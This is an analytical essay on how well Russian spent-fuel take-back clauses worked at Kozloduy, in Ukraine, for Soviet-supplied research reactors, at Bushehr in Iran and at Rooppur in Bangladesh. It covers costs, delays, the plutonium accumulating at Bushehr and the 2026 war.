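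Bulgaria could wait to ship its spent fuel because it had opened a storage pool at Kozloduy in 1989, but by the mid-1990s its storage was nearly full. In March 1995 the Bulgarian energy committee announced that Russia had agreed to reprocess fuel from the four VVER-440 reactors. Bulgaria renewed its contract in November 1997. Without shipments, all storage at the site would have been full by 2001, and the plant could not have run for long after that.

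The first train left in mid-September 1998 with 240 assemblies in eight carriages. Bulgaria paid $640 a kilogram, or $18.7 million in total, plus insurance and transit. The four small reactors would discharge about 50 tonnes a year at 70% of capacity, so the train removed about seven months' worth. To stop the ponds from filling further, Bulgaria would have needed nearly two such trains a year, together costing about $32 million.

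Adamov, the Russian atomic energy minister, had also suggested that the price would soon rise to $1,000 a kilogram, and the 1995 decree required Bulgaria to take back the waste. Within a decade, Bulgaria had gone from returning its fuel for free, with no waste sent back, to paying for the return and having to take the waste. It was in a much weaker position in 1997 than when it ordered the reactors in the 1970s, because the fuel was already in its ponds and only Russia was offering to take it.

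The route was also a problem because the train had to cross Moldova, whose parliament unexpectedly refused in July 1998 to ratify the transit agreement, arguing that it broke Moldovan environmental and other laws. Moldova eventually allowed one shipment. Bulgaria also had to settle transit with Transdniestr, a breakaway region of Moldova, and began negotiating with Romania for another route. The Russian ministry planned a meeting of the transit countries in Moscow that December to find a workable route. Many Eastern European countries later gave up on sending fuel to Russia because of high Ukrainian transit prices, according to a BBC report carried by the Bulgarian news agency Novinite.

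Bulgaria nevertheless kept shipping fuel for more than twenty years. EUobserver's *Bulgaria's nuclear waste dilemma exposes storage failures across Europe* puts the total at about 8,500 assemblies, which leaves some 5,400 for the second period. Under the later terms, waste from fuel used before Bulgaria joined the European Union on 1 January 2007 stays in Russia, and waste from fuel used after that should come back. Bulgaria still owns the recovered uranium and plutonium, which are stored in Russia, though it is not clear that it has any use for them. It also pays for the reprocessing, whereas the Soviet Union charged nothing and could use the metals itself.

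In 2015 the head of Bulgaria's state waste company expected Russia to return 180 tonnes of high-level waste between 2025 and 2035, according to Novinite's *Russia to Return to Bulgaria 180 Tonnes of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2015). Bulgaria has sent no spent fuel to Russia since 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. The Kozloduy plant has nearly 4,500 spent assemblies on site, and its two remaining reactors add 84 a year. If nothing changes, the plant's wet store will be full in 2032. A draft government strategy would allow reprocessing in an EU country instead, and the option it lists is France after 2030.

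### Plants that could not take all the fuel

The Soviet Union built three main types of power reactor but finished a reprocessing plant, RT-1, for only one of them, the VVER-440. In the mid-1990s, 26 VVER-440s were running in seven countries. Together they discharged about 320 tonnes of spent fuel a year, based on the survey's figure of 12.3 tonnes for a reactor at 70% of capacity. RT-1's design capacity would have covered that, but by the early 2000s the plant was running at well under half its design capacity.

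The 19 VVER-1000s then in operation discharged between 360 and 400 tonnes of fuel a year. It went to the pool at Zheleznogorsk because Russia could not find the money to finish the second plant there, RT-2. The pool was at least 20% full in 1994, a third full by 1998 and, according to Dmitriev, 57% full a few years later. Mayak's storage was between 50% and 70% full in the mid-1990s. Buyers of VVER-1000s could still send their spent fuel to Russia, but only for storage.

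Nobody reprocessed fuel from the third type, the RBMK, because it contained too little plutonium to justify the cost. Lithuania, which had two RBMKs at Ignalina, had a take-back agreement with the Soviet Union until 1991 but never shipped any fuel under it. Ignalina's storage was full by the end of 1994, and the plant began to use casks. Lithuania's return promise was formally the same as Hungary's, but the supplier had no plant that could use the fuel, so it had no reason to collect it.

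Russia's own plants were also short of storage space. By the end of 1994, the ponds were too full for operators to empty a reactor core in an emergency at all the Leningrad and Kursk units and at two units each at Smolensk and Novovoronezh. Most of these were RBMKs, so foreign fuel had not caused the shortage, but a Russian official deciding how much to spend on storage would have had good reason to put the domestic problem first.

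### Ukraine's fuel and a governor's refusal

Ukraine routinely sent its spent VVER fuel to Russia while both were Soviet republics, and Ukrainian fuel made up most of the Zheleznogorsk pool in the mid-1990s. In 1992, when Ukraine was a foreign country, a new Russian environmental law stopped the shipments. Ukrainian ponds filled quickly. In December 1993 the Zaporizhzhia plant ordered fourteen dry storage casks from Duke Engineering, an American company. The Ukrainian government then warned that the plant would have to shut down unless it had new storage within a year, and the US Department of Energy agreed to pay for three casks, about two years after the shipments stopped.

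Shipments restarted under new contracts. Rosatom dates them from 1993, and the Rivne plant signed a contract for its two VVER-440s in 1994. In October 1998 Alexander Lebed, governor of the Krasnoyarsk region, where Zheleznogorsk lies, told the Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, by telegram that he would not let in any more spent fuel unless the price rose from $285 to $500 a kilogram. Nilsen (1998), drawing on The Moscow Times, reports that Lebed's deputy accused Ukraine of settling its debts in vegetable oil and other food. The refusal held up a shipment from Zaporizhzhia.

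Ukraine had presumably done nothing to cause the timing, and the federal ministry in Moscow still wanted the business. A regional politician who had not signed the contract, and whose voters lived near the storage pool, stopped the shipment. He complained, reasonably enough, that the region was storing fuel for a plant nobody was building and that part of the payment came as cooking oil.

Ukrainian fuel kept arriving in Russia after the refusal. Rosatom told Bellona (2018) that it had 3,360 tonnes of Ukrainian fuel by 2018. At about nine kilograms of plutonium per tonne, that amounts to some 30 tonnes of plutonium no longer in Ukraine, so the return has worked for a government whose main worry is plutonium.

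Under the contracts, Ukraine must take back the reprocessing waste for permanent storage. Bellona expected several thousand tonnes of it. The high-level glass would weigh only 340 to 500 tonnes at the usual rate for reprocessing, so Bellona's figure presumably includes less radioactive waste. In 2018, 25 years after the first deliveries, Rosatom had not reprocessed any of the fuel and did not expect to return waste until 2025. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes a delivery on that schedule very unlikely. Ukraine also had no repository for the waste and had not chosen a site for one. In practice, the supplier keeps everything, as it did under Bulgaria's terms before 1988, though neither side agreed to this.

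### Research reactors and the cost of collecting late

The Soviet Union supplied many research reactors, which are small reactors for experiments and training, to friendly countries and its own republics. It often supplied them with highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20% uranium-235 and can be used in weapons if the enrichment is high enough. Some of this fuel was routinely sent back in Soviet times, and the rest was returned decades later at American expense. This is the closest case in the nuclear record to a comparison between an agreed return and a later offer.

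The reactor at Uzbekistan's Institute of Nuclear Physics started up in 1959. Lebedev reports in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies* that it sent back 449 spent assemblies between 1974 and 1991, about 25 a year. Returns then stopped. Lebedev, who worked for Techsnabexport, the Russian company handling such deals, attributes this to the operators' lack of money and to the 1995 Russian rules on importing spent fuel, which did not apply to research reactors. There was no legal route until the laws of 2001. By then the institute was storing 259 spent assemblies, most of them highly enriched, 137 kilometres from the Afghan border.

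The United States, Russia and the IAEA began talks in 1999 on returning such fuel to Russia, and the US and Russian governments signed their agreement in May 2004. The IAEA's *Experience of Shipping Russian-origin Research Reactor Spent Fuel to the Russian Federation* (2009) describes how the programme worked. The United States paid for removal and reprocessing, and in return a country had to convert its reactors to low-enriched fuel or shut them down. Each shipment also needed agreements between Russia and the sending country and with any transit country. The IAEA's model schedule allowed nearly two years for preparations.

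Uzbekistan sent its first post-Soviet shipment of spent fuel to Russia in January 2006, about fifteen years after the last Soviet-era return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uzbekistan Sends Spent Nuclear Fuel to Russia*, the operation took six years to plan and moved nearly 139 pounds (63 kilograms) of HEU in four shipments over 16 days. Rosatom (2015) reports that the last HEU left in September 2015. It was 27 litres of liquid fuel from a second reactor, flown out in a special container. That was 24 years after routine returns had stopped, though part of the delay was unavoidable because the second reactor ran until 2013.

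According to *Russian Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Repatriation from the Reactor Country* (Svoboda, Podlaha and Svitak, 2014), American aid for the Czech removal was about $31 million and the Czech finance ministry's share was about $15 million. Together that is about $81,000 for each of the 568 assemblies that the institute at Řež sent to Russia in December 2007. Bulgaria paid $78,000 for each of its power-reactor assemblies in 1998, but those held about 120 kilograms of uranium each. Research-reactor assemblies hold far less. If the 63 kilograms from Uzbekistan came from the 256 assemblies that Lebedev said were due to go, each held about a quarter of a kilogram.

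The Czech figure overstates the cost of a typical return, because the Czech return was the pilot project and included designing and making 16 new transport casks. The same casks later carried fuel from Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Ukraine, Belarus, Serbia and Vietnam, and had moved more than 3,400 assemblies by the end of 2013. But nobody paid for the casks until the fuel had been accumulating for up to fifty years.

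By May 2009 the programme had brought back 838 kilograms of fresh and spent highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 19 shipments. The NNSA, the American agency that ran it, lists 80 kilograms from the Czech Republic, 14.4 from Latvia and 6.3 from Bulgaria (NNSA, 2008). These amounts are small, but a few dozen kilograms of HEU can be enough for a weapon, and some countries handed over all they had.

The programme also had a deadline, which the Bushehr clause lacks. In February 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin committed to finish shipping the spent HEU fuel then in storage outside reactors by the end of 2010. Of the 106 cask loads that Svoboda and colleagues list between 2007 and 2013, 51 were shipped in the fifteen months before December 2010. Limited numbers of casks and long licensing times would have caused some bunching anyway, but the timing suggests that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline.

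The comparison between routine and late returns has a serious weakness. The Uzbek returns of 1974 to 1991 took place inside one country, so they were closer to an internal transfer than to an export with a return clause. Lebedev says that the Soviet Union normally did not take back research-reactor fuel from foreign countries. The foreign reactors are therefore a useful case, because they had no return arrangement and kept their fuel. The Řež reactor started in 1957, and its first spent fuel to leave under the programme did so in 2007. There is also no cost figure for the Soviet-era returns to compare with the $46 million. The evidence shows that late removal was slow and expensive, but not how much a return clause would have saved.

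A research reactor produces no electricity to sell, so its operator often can't pay for disposal, whereas the Kozloduy power plant could find $18.7 million when it had to. A country's entire stock of research fuel may fit on one train, while a large power reactor discharges about 20 tonnes every year. HEU gave the United States a reason to pay that it did not have for Bulgarian power fuel. Mayak could easily reprocess the Uzbek fuel, so the programme never depended on an unfinished plant.

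The programme also differed from an ordinary buyback because the owners were glad to be rid of the fuel. Fourteen of the fifteen governments the IAEA approached were willing to send it. They received free removal and help converting their reactors. An owner who valued the material would presumably have asked for much more.

Even under these conditions, the contract terms on waste needed careful drafting. Russia offered to keep the reprocessing waste permanently or send it back, and the Czechs chose to take it back, after 2024 for the first shipment and after 2033 for the second. It amounts to only four canisters in two steel cylinders. The return had to comply with laws that did not yet exist, so after some argument the two sides agreed that it would follow whatever law and international practice applied at the time. To limit disputes two decades later, they also wrote into the contract the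 composition of the waste, the method for calculating its quantity and the quality checks on the glass.

A buyer can also refuse to return fuel because it doubts that the supplier's plant is safe. Germany planned to send 951 spent fuel rods from the former East German research reactor at Rossendorf to Mayak, and its radiation protection office had approved the transport. Deutsche Welle reported that the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, then refused permission because a government study had found that safe processing at Mayak could not be guaranteed. The rods stayed in a German store at Ahaus.

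## Bushehr, where spent fuel promised to Russia has accumulated

The return clause at Bushehr came ten years after the contract to build the reactor. Kraftwerk Union, a West German company, started the plant in 1975 and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution, and Iraqi aircraft damaged the unfinished buildings in the 1980s. In January 1995 Russia contracted to complete the first unit as a VVER-1000. Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement* puts the price at about $800 million. According to Kucia, in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*, Moscow assured Washington that it would import and reprocess the spent fuel, but it settled no formal terms with Iran.

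### How Iran came to accept the clause

The Minatom papers that exposed this gap reached Greenpeace in July 2002, around the time Russia announced rough plans for five more reactors in Iran. Spencer Abraham, the American energy secretary, visited Moscow days later and sharply criticised those plans. When Digges asked the ministry about the spent fuel in August, the first deputy minister, Lev Ryabev, said officials had drawn up documents to guarantee its return. A ministry spokesman expected the two sides to sign by the end of the month, but could not say whether Iran would have to pay.

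The United States originally wanted Russia to abandon Bushehr, arguing that the project would give Iran expertise and equipment useful for a weapon. Presidents Bush and Putin clashed over it in May 2002. Two months later, American officials said they would stop objecting in public if Russia took steps to reduce the risk, such as requiring Iran to return the spent fuel. Washington also wanted Russia to withhold the fuel contract until Iran concluded an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers. Arms Control Today found it unclear how far Moscow ever pressed this condition.

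The clause therefore mainly met an American demand. Iran's reactor had never run, so Iran, unlike Bulgaria in the 1990s, had no full spent fuel ponds to empty.

In December 2002 the Russian minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, finished negotiating a spent fuel return agreement with Iranian officials but did not sign it, because other Russian ministries still had to approve it. He hoped to sign within a month, but it took 26 months.

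Money seems to have caused much of the delay. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* attributes two years of it to Iran's reluctance to return the used fuel without being paid for it. Iran also had reason to distrust foreign fuel suppliers. In 1974 it lent more than $1 billion to the French atomic energy commission and took a 10% share in a uranium enrichment plant in France, but it never received any enriched uranium from the plant. When Iran asked for its share of the uranium in 1991, France refused, citing sanctions. This history makes Iran's reluctance less of a "mystery" than Digges (2005) thought, though it doesn't prove that Iran wanted to keep the spent fuel as a reserve.

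Russia and Iran signed the spent fuel return agreement at Bushehr on 27 February 2005. They kept the timing and costs confidential, and Digges reported that they still disagreed about who should pay for the return. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the return would happen in around ten years and that Iran, which had initially asked for payment, would finance it.

### What Russia could withhold

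Russia secured Iran's agreement to return the spent fuel by withholding fresh fuel. Kucia reported that Russia refused to ship any until the two sides had settled the return, and when they signed in 2005 the first batch was waiting in Siberia. Iran could not run the reactor without that fuel and had no other supplier. Its enrichment programme might eventually have produced a substitute, but in 2005 Iran had suspended enrichment during talks with France, Britain and Germany.

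Russia also controlled the pace of construction, and some Western officials thought it used this to press Iran on enrichment. In September 2006 the two sides agreed that the fuel would arrive by March 2007. Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* reports that American and European officials still believed Moscow was deliberately slowing the work. The evidence for this is mixed. The Russian side blamed technical problems, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed both those and the contractor's incompetence. The reactor combined German, Russian and Iranian parts, and the manuals for about 11,000 pieces of the older equipment were missing, so technical problems could have caused delays without any political pressure.

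Once operators had loaded the first fuel, by December 2010, Russia could no longer threaten to withhold it, but it still had some leverage. The reactor needs new fuel about once a year, and Russia could in principle have refused to ship the next load until Iran returned a spent one. There is no sign that it ever tried. An exporter of AI chips would not have this option, because a chip keeps working without new deliveries.

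### The record since 2011

The reactor joined the Iranian grid in September 2011 and entered commercial operation two years later. In 2005 a Russian government expert, assuming a start in late 2006 and two years of cooling, told Arms Control Today that the first spent fuel might go back to Russia in 2011. Other Russian officials told the Americans that the fuel would have to stay in Iran for three to five years. The reactor started nearly five years late, which moves the expert's estimate to about 2016, or about 2019 with the longest cooling time. On any of these assumptions, some fuel should have left Iran well before the war of 2026.

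There seems to be no report that any spent fuel from Bushehr has gone back to Russia. In April 2015 a Rosatom spokesman told TASS that the protocol provided for the fuel's return and that, after the signing, "all worries were gone". According to the World Nuclear Association, Article 3 of the November 2014 protocol on eight further reactors also commits Russia to taking back all their used fuel, which the FAOLEX summary of the protocol leaves unclear. Russia had repeated its commitment and extended it to reactors it had not yet built, apparently without having collected any fuel from the operating one.

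The clearest evidence came from Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, who said in spring 2026 that the site held 210 tonnes of spent fuel and another 72 tonnes of fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant*. In *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War*, Bellona analyst Gorchakov (2026) places the 72 tonnes in the reactor core. He estimates that a VVER-1000 would have discharged roughly 210 tonnes since 2011, and infers that the spent fuel has accumulated despite the return agreement.

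A rough calculation supports him. *Lo que falta en las conversaciones entre Estados Unidos e Irán*, a Spanish version of an article by the American non-proliferation analyst Henry Sokolski, cites an IAEA database figure of about 7.85 million megawatt-days for the reactor's heat output. A VVER-1000 produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so this is a little over seven years at full power, or about ten years at 70% of capacity. At 20 tonnes of spent fuel for each year at 70%, the reactor would have discharged about 205 tonnes. The method is too crude to rule out one small shipment, but regular returns would have left much less fuel on the site.

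The 2005 contract covered ten years of fuel, and Russian fuel was still reaching the plant in 2026, so the parties must have extended or replaced it. They may also have agreed then on a price and timetable for returning the spent fuel and kept both confidential, as they did in 2005. If a timetable exists, the amount of spent fuel at the site suggests they have not kept to it.

### Why the fuel has stayed

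Part of the 210 tonnes had not cooled long enough to ship. If every batch had to stay in the pond for five years, about 100 tonnes was too fresh to move when the war began. Iran could have shipped the other 110 tonnes or so, and more if three years of cooling was enough.

The governments disagreed about the cost of returning the fuel in 2005, but there is no published evidence that they still disagreed later. At the $640 a kilogram that Bulgaria paid in 1998, sending back 110 tonnes would have cost about $70 million, and returning newly discharged fuel would cost about $13 million a year. Iran's atomic energy organisation estimated in 2019 that the reactor saved $660 million worth of oil a year, so Iran could presumably have afforded to return the fuel if it had wanted to.

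There is little evidence that sanctions explain why spent fuel has accumulated at Bushehr. TASS said in 2015 that international sanctions had never targeted the plant, and Russia went on supplying it with fuel and staff. Restrictions on Iranian banks may have made it hard for Iran to pay for the return in convertible currency, as the 1992 agreement requires, but Iran would have had the same difficulty paying for fresh fuel, which kept arriving.

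Russian storage was tight in the early 2000s, but not tight enough to explain why no fuel has been returned. The Zheleznogorsk pool, where the Iranian fuel was to go, accepted Ukrainian fuel for years, and the 210 tonnes at Bushehr is about a sixteenth of what Ukraine has sent to Russia since 1993. Security there was also a concern. Digges reported that in early 2003 agents of the FSB, the Russian security service, tested the guards at Zheleznogorsk's unfinished reprocessing plant by planting a papier-mâché bomb, which went unnoticed for several days.

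The most likely explanation is that neither Iran nor Russia had much reason to hurry. Iran had resisted the clause and would probably have to pay for each shipment. Russia would be taking fuel it could not yet reprocess. The United States had asked for the clause, but by the 2010s it was focused on Iranian enrichment. In the 2015 Lausanne deal, Iran agreed not to reprocess spent fuel, which dealt with the plutonium problem on paper and made removal look less urgent.

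Without a deadline, the delay never clearly put either side in breach, which made all this easier. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no official on either side appears to have said why the fuel stayed. But the explanation fits the record better than any single obstacle does.

### Two tonnes of plutonium

At the usual plutonium content of about 1%, the stock at Bushehr works out as follows:

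210 tonnes × 1% = 2.1 tonnes, or 2,100 kilograms

The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. By that measure, 2,100 kilograms is about 260 significant quantities. Sokolski, quoted by the American Foreign Policy Council, also estimates 2,100 kilograms and describes it as enough for more than 200 bombs.

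About 800 kilograms of spent fuel contains one significant quantity of plutonium, enough for one bomb. A VVER-1000 core has 163 assemblies, so if a full core is 72 tonnes, each assembly holds about 440 kilograms of fuel and two would contain a significant quantity. Each year of normal operation adds about 200 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities.

This worry predates the reactor's start-up. In June 2003 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a congressional committee that Iran could build "over 80 nuclear weapons" from Bushehr's plutonium if the reactor ran for five to six years and Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The return clause was supposed to address this concern by sending most of the plutonium to Siberia before Iran might want it.

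### How realistic the weapons risk is

Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who now runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that American negotiators have focused on the wrong material. By his count, Iran's enriched uranium would make about eleven bombs and lies in canisters under rubble at Isfahan, while enough plutonium for 200 is in an accessible pond. He claims that Iran could build its first plutonium bomb as quickly as its first uranium one.

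Sokolski also considers the inspections too infrequent. In Fox News' *Experts warn Trump administration any Iran deal must close plutonium pathway*, he says the IAEA last visited Bushehr on 27 August 2025. Even in normal times, he says, inspectors came only every 90 days, which would give Iran enough time to remove fuel and possibly make weapons from it. He wants the agency to monitor the reactor and the spent fuel pond in nearly real time, as it once monitored Iran's enrichment plants. He says Iran refused an earlier request from the agency for such monitoring at Bushehr.

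David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, is "highly skeptical" that Iran would take this route. He says the archive of Iran's earlier weapons work contains nothing on a plutonium bomb, so Iran would need a new design. He expects that inspectors or others would detect a diversion, and that Russia would then cut off the fuel and shut down a power plant worth billions of dollars. He also says that almost all the plutonium is reactor-grade, and that getting a large explosion from it is possible but difficult.

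Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favours a hard line on Iran, agrees with much of this. She points out that Iran would have to acquire and equip a reprocessing plant illegally, and that it has not focused on plutonium since the early 2000s. She also credits Russia with insisting that inspectors return to Bushehr after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Gorchakov also thinks a diversion is highly unlikely.

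The quality of the plutonium is the weakest of these arguments, since even Albright accepts that reactor-grade material can produce a weapon. Some of Iran's plutonium may also be better suited to weapons than most reactor-grade material. In October 2012 the operators unloaded the fuel after only two months of use, apparently because of metal fragments in the cooling water, and the IAEA seems not to have received a full account at the time. Fuel removed that early contains little plutonium, but that plutonium is close to weapons grade. This no longer matters if the assemblies later went back into the reactor for a normal period of use.

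Iran's apparent lack of a reprocessing plant is a much stronger argument. It had no known plant in 2005, although it had carried out related experiments, and in 2026 Stricker still treated one as something Iran would have to obtain. A hidden plant can't be ruled out, since Iran declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow only after others had exposed them. But a hidden plant would need spent fuel, which would have to leave Bushehr in heavy shielded casks that satellites or drones have a fair chance of spotting.

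Albright's point about Russian retaliation holds in peacetime but is less convincing in a war, when Iran might expect to lose the power station anyway.

A plutonium bomb from Bushehr therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. The risk is more serious over several decades, because the fuel's protective radiation fades while the stock keeps growing. Sokolski notes in *Plutonium From Bushehr* that suppliers expect the large reactors they now plan for the Middle East to run for up to 80 years, long enough for a friendly government to turn hostile. Work on Bushehr began under the Shah, when Iran was an American ally.

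There is less disagreement about what to do. Sokolski wants Russia to remove the fuel, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* (2026). Stricker also suggests this, along with monthly inspections. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi has argued, in an exchange with Sokolski, that people overstate the danger. Negotiators have not yet addressed the question. Schiff (2026), in *Addressing Iran's Plutonium Pathway*, notes that the memorandum the United States and Iran agreed in Islamabad in June 2026 does not cover reprocessing spent fuel.

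### The war of 2026 and the refuelling

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike that day landed a few hundred metres from the Bushehr plant. Iran reported that projectiles hit the plant's grounds on 17, 24 and 27 March, without casualties or damage. On 4 April a suspected Israeli attack reportedly killed an Iranian guard near the plant, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

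Rosatom began to evacuate its people on the first day. It still had 639 Russians at the site on 3 March, about 320 by the end of the month, and around 20 after the last large group left in April. For a time its managers could not reach the leaders of Iran's nuclear industry. Sputnik's *Rosatom Did Everything to Build New Reactors at Iranian Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that by early April they were receiving what Likhachev called signals, but had no telephone line or personal contact. Outsiders disagreed on whether the reactor was running. Gorchakov, citing Likhachev, wrote on 3 April that it was still operating, while *Blocking Iran's Other Option* (Sokolski, 2026) described it on the same day as being in cold shutdown.

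Nobody could have collected spent fuel under fire, since even a peacetime shipment takes many months to prepare. Moving the fuel might also have been more dangerous than leaving it in the pond. Sokolski warns that bombing spent fuel in transit could release radiation among some 250,000 people living in or near Bushehr. In a war, the 1992 agreement provides only for consultation.

Russia and Iran had roughly six years before the war when they could have used the clause, from about 2019, when the earliest batches had cooled enough on even the most cautious estimate, to the first strikes in June 2025. If they had sent back each batch after five years, about 100 tonnes would have been on the site in February 2026 instead of 210. The remaining fuel would still have contained about a tonne of plutonium, or some 125 significant quantities. Shortening the wait to three years would have reduced the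 total to about 60 tonnes, but no return clause can remove all the spent fuel from a working reactor, because the fuel has to cool on site first.

The clause still has some value after a war. The treaty and the Russian law that permits the import are already in place, so governments would not have to spend years negotiating a legal basis, as they did for the Soviet research-reactor fuel. Negotiators of a settlement between Washington and Tehran could ask for a timetable under the existing promise, which should be easier than asking Iran for a new concession. Iran would still have to cooperate, and Russia would have to be willing to take the fuel.

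Russian staff came back slowly. The first five to return in August brought the total to 25, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). Likhachev said Rosatom could restore its full presence only once the United States and Iran had finalised their ceasefire, according to Sputnik's *Construction of New Units at Bushehr Nuclear Plant Continues* (2026). By 13 November, 180 Russians were on the site, and he planned to have 300 soon, Interfax reported. Most had come to build the second and third units.

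Meanwhile, the first unit was shut down for scheduled refuelling around the end of September. Shortly before mid-November, Likhachev said 31 specialists were working on it. Vestnik Kavkaza reported that they had completed the repairs and that fresh fuel had reached the unit. Iran reconnected the plant to the grid on 24 November, according to TASS's *Bushehr NPP’s Unit 1 reconnected to Iran’s power grid after refuelling*.

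A few dozen specialists were enough to keep the reactor supplied in a year when the two countries had struggled even to talk by telephone. Delivering fresh fuel is much easier than removing spent fuel, because fresh uranium fuel needs no heavy shielding, and both sides wanted the electricity. A normal refuelling moves about 20 tonnes of spent fuel from the reactor to the pond. Unless some of the older fuel left unannounced, Bushehr ended the year with about 230 tonnes of spent fuel.

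## Rooppur, where the customer wants the fuel removed

From the start, Bangladesh wanted Russia to take back Rooppur's spent fuel, whereas Iran accepted a return clause reluctantly, after Russia had withheld the fresh fuel for Bushehr. *All confusion on spent fuel issue removed, claims Minister* (Begum, 2016) reports the science ministry's account that Bangladesh had signed memoranda of understanding with France, the United States and China, but chose Russia because no other country agreed to take the spent fuel.

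This is plausible, since France reprocesses foreign fuel but sends the waste back. But the ministry was defending a contract it had already signed, and Russia had also agreed to lend 90% of the money. China had offered funding in 2008, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh* (2026), so the loan can't be the whole explanation either.

Bangladesh had a strong financial reason to want the clause. Rooppur's two reactors would produce about 2,700 tonnes of spent fuel over sixty years. Burying that much in a national repository would cost about €1.1 billion by the Finnish formula, and probably more.

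The public also worried about the waste. At a seminar in Dhaka in February 2017, people feared that the spent fuel would stay in the country (Topychkanov 2017, *Why the Bangladeshi Public Has Concerns Over the Rooppur Nuclear Project*). Topychkanov thought the authorities had published far too little about the plant, and that explaining the return arrangement would calm some of the fears. Six months after the seminar, the head of the plant company, Mohammad Shawkat Akbar, promoted the return agreement as protection from "the hazard of nuclear waste" (Acharjee 2017, *Dhaka, Moscow to ink deal on nuclear waste disposal*). Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina repeated the promise when Russia handed over the first fuel in October 2023, according to the news agency UNB.

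### From a verbal promise to a treaty

It is unclear how firm the promise was at first. Bellona reported in November 2011 that Rosatom had given Bangladesh a verbal guarantee. But Topychkanov traces the duty to the construction agreement of 2 November 2011, and says that under it Russia would transport the fuel by its own means.

By 2016 ministry officials thought Russia had changed its position. They told Begum that Russia had earlier agreed simply to remove the fuel but now wanted a separate agreement on "importing" it, with the cost of transporting it still to be discussed. They expected this to raise the project's cost. The science minister, Yeafes Osman, spent a week in Russia that November and said on his return that there was "no confusion".

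The change has an innocent explanation. Russian law requires a treaty and a commercial contract for such imports, so a second agreement was necessary regardless of the first one's terms. But Bangladesh may have believed that the price of the plant covered transport. If so, it learned otherwise after signing the $12.65 billion construction contract in December 2015 and the $11.38 billion loan in July 2016, when it was too late to switch suppliers.

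The two sides initialled a draft agreement on 15 March 2017. The Bangladeshi cabinet approved it on 5 June, and Osman and Rosatom's Likhachev signed it in Moscow on 30 August, three months before builders poured the first concrete. The first fuel arrived in October 2023, and operators began loading the first reactor on 28 April 2026. The reactor started a chain reaction in October and first supplied the grid on 17 November. According to Prothom Alo's *Rooppur power plant*, the last fuel delivery of this phase reached the site on 1 December, leaving the plant with enough fuel for two years.

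### When the first fuel could leave

The last deliveries included 48 assemblies for the first refuelling of Unit 1, which has 163 assemblies in its core. At the 534 kilograms of fuel per assembly that Nuclear Engineering International (2017) reported, the first refuelling will produce:

48 × 534 kg = 25.6 tonnes of spent fuel

Rosatom's construction company had expected only 42 assemblies. At the new rate, the two reactors would discharge about 51 tonnes a year instead of 45. The first refuelling may not be typical, so the long-run figure could still be 45. The Russian news site Pravda.ru reports that TVEL may offer refuelling every 18 months, which would also change the figure if the plant adopted it.

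Rosatom plans the first refuelling after a one-year fuel cycle, according to Sabah's *Rosatom'dan Bangladeş'e nükleer yakıt sevkiyatı* (2026). Interfax reports that Rosatom expects the reactor to reach full power in late January or early February 2027. If the year runs from either grid connection or full power, operators would remove the first spent fuel between November 2027 and February 2028. The shipping date then depends on how long the fuel has to cool.

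| Cooling time | Basis | First possible shipment | Spent fuel on site if every later batch leaves on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Minimum at Russian plants | Late 2030 or early 2031 | About 135 tonnes |
| 5 years | Minimum in some countries | Late 2032 or early 2033 | About 225 tonnes |
| 10 years | Operator's statement in 2026 | Late 2037 or early 2038 | About 450 tonnes |

The three-year date is unlikely, because the parties have apparently not yet agreed on a price. Osman said in 2017 that ships would collect the fuel every five to seven years from the start of commercial operation (The Financial Express, *Spent fuel deal likely to be signed on Aug 30*). Commercial operation should begin in late 2027, after a ten-month trial, so the first ship would come between 2032 and 2034. But in May 2026 Zahedul Hasan, the head of the operating company, told The New Nation that the fuel would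 stay in cooling pools for around ten years (*Inside Bangladesh's first nuclear power plant*).

The first return will therefore probably happen between 2032 and 2038, 15 to 21 years after the signature. Hasan may only have been describing how long the pools can hold the fuel. If he meant the planned storage time, the first return has already been delayed by about four years, and the reactor has not yet produced any spent fuel. If every batch stayed ten years, Rooppur would hold about twice as much spent fuel as Bushehr had when the war began in 2026.

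That stock would contain about 4.5 tonnes of plutonium, but it would cause less alarm abroad. Bangladesh is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has had an additional protocol in force since 2001, which gives inspectors the wider powers Washington wanted in Iran.

### A price to be agreed later

Osman said a separate deal would cover the costs of shipping, storage and maintenance, and that the two sides would sign it before the fuel was ready to leave. He expected the plant company to pay these costs from its electricity income. There seems to be no report that the two sides have signed the deal.

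Returning the spent fuel would probably cost little compared with the plant itself. At the $640 a kilogram that Bulgaria paid in 1998, returning 45 tonnes a year would cost about $29 million. That is about 0.15 US cents per kilowatt-hour if the reactors run at 90% of capacity and generate about 18.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.3 cents if the price has doubled with inflation. Officials at the state power board put the average loan repayment at about $680 million a year, according to The Financial Express' *Concerns growing over Rooppur power plant's viability amid high costs*.

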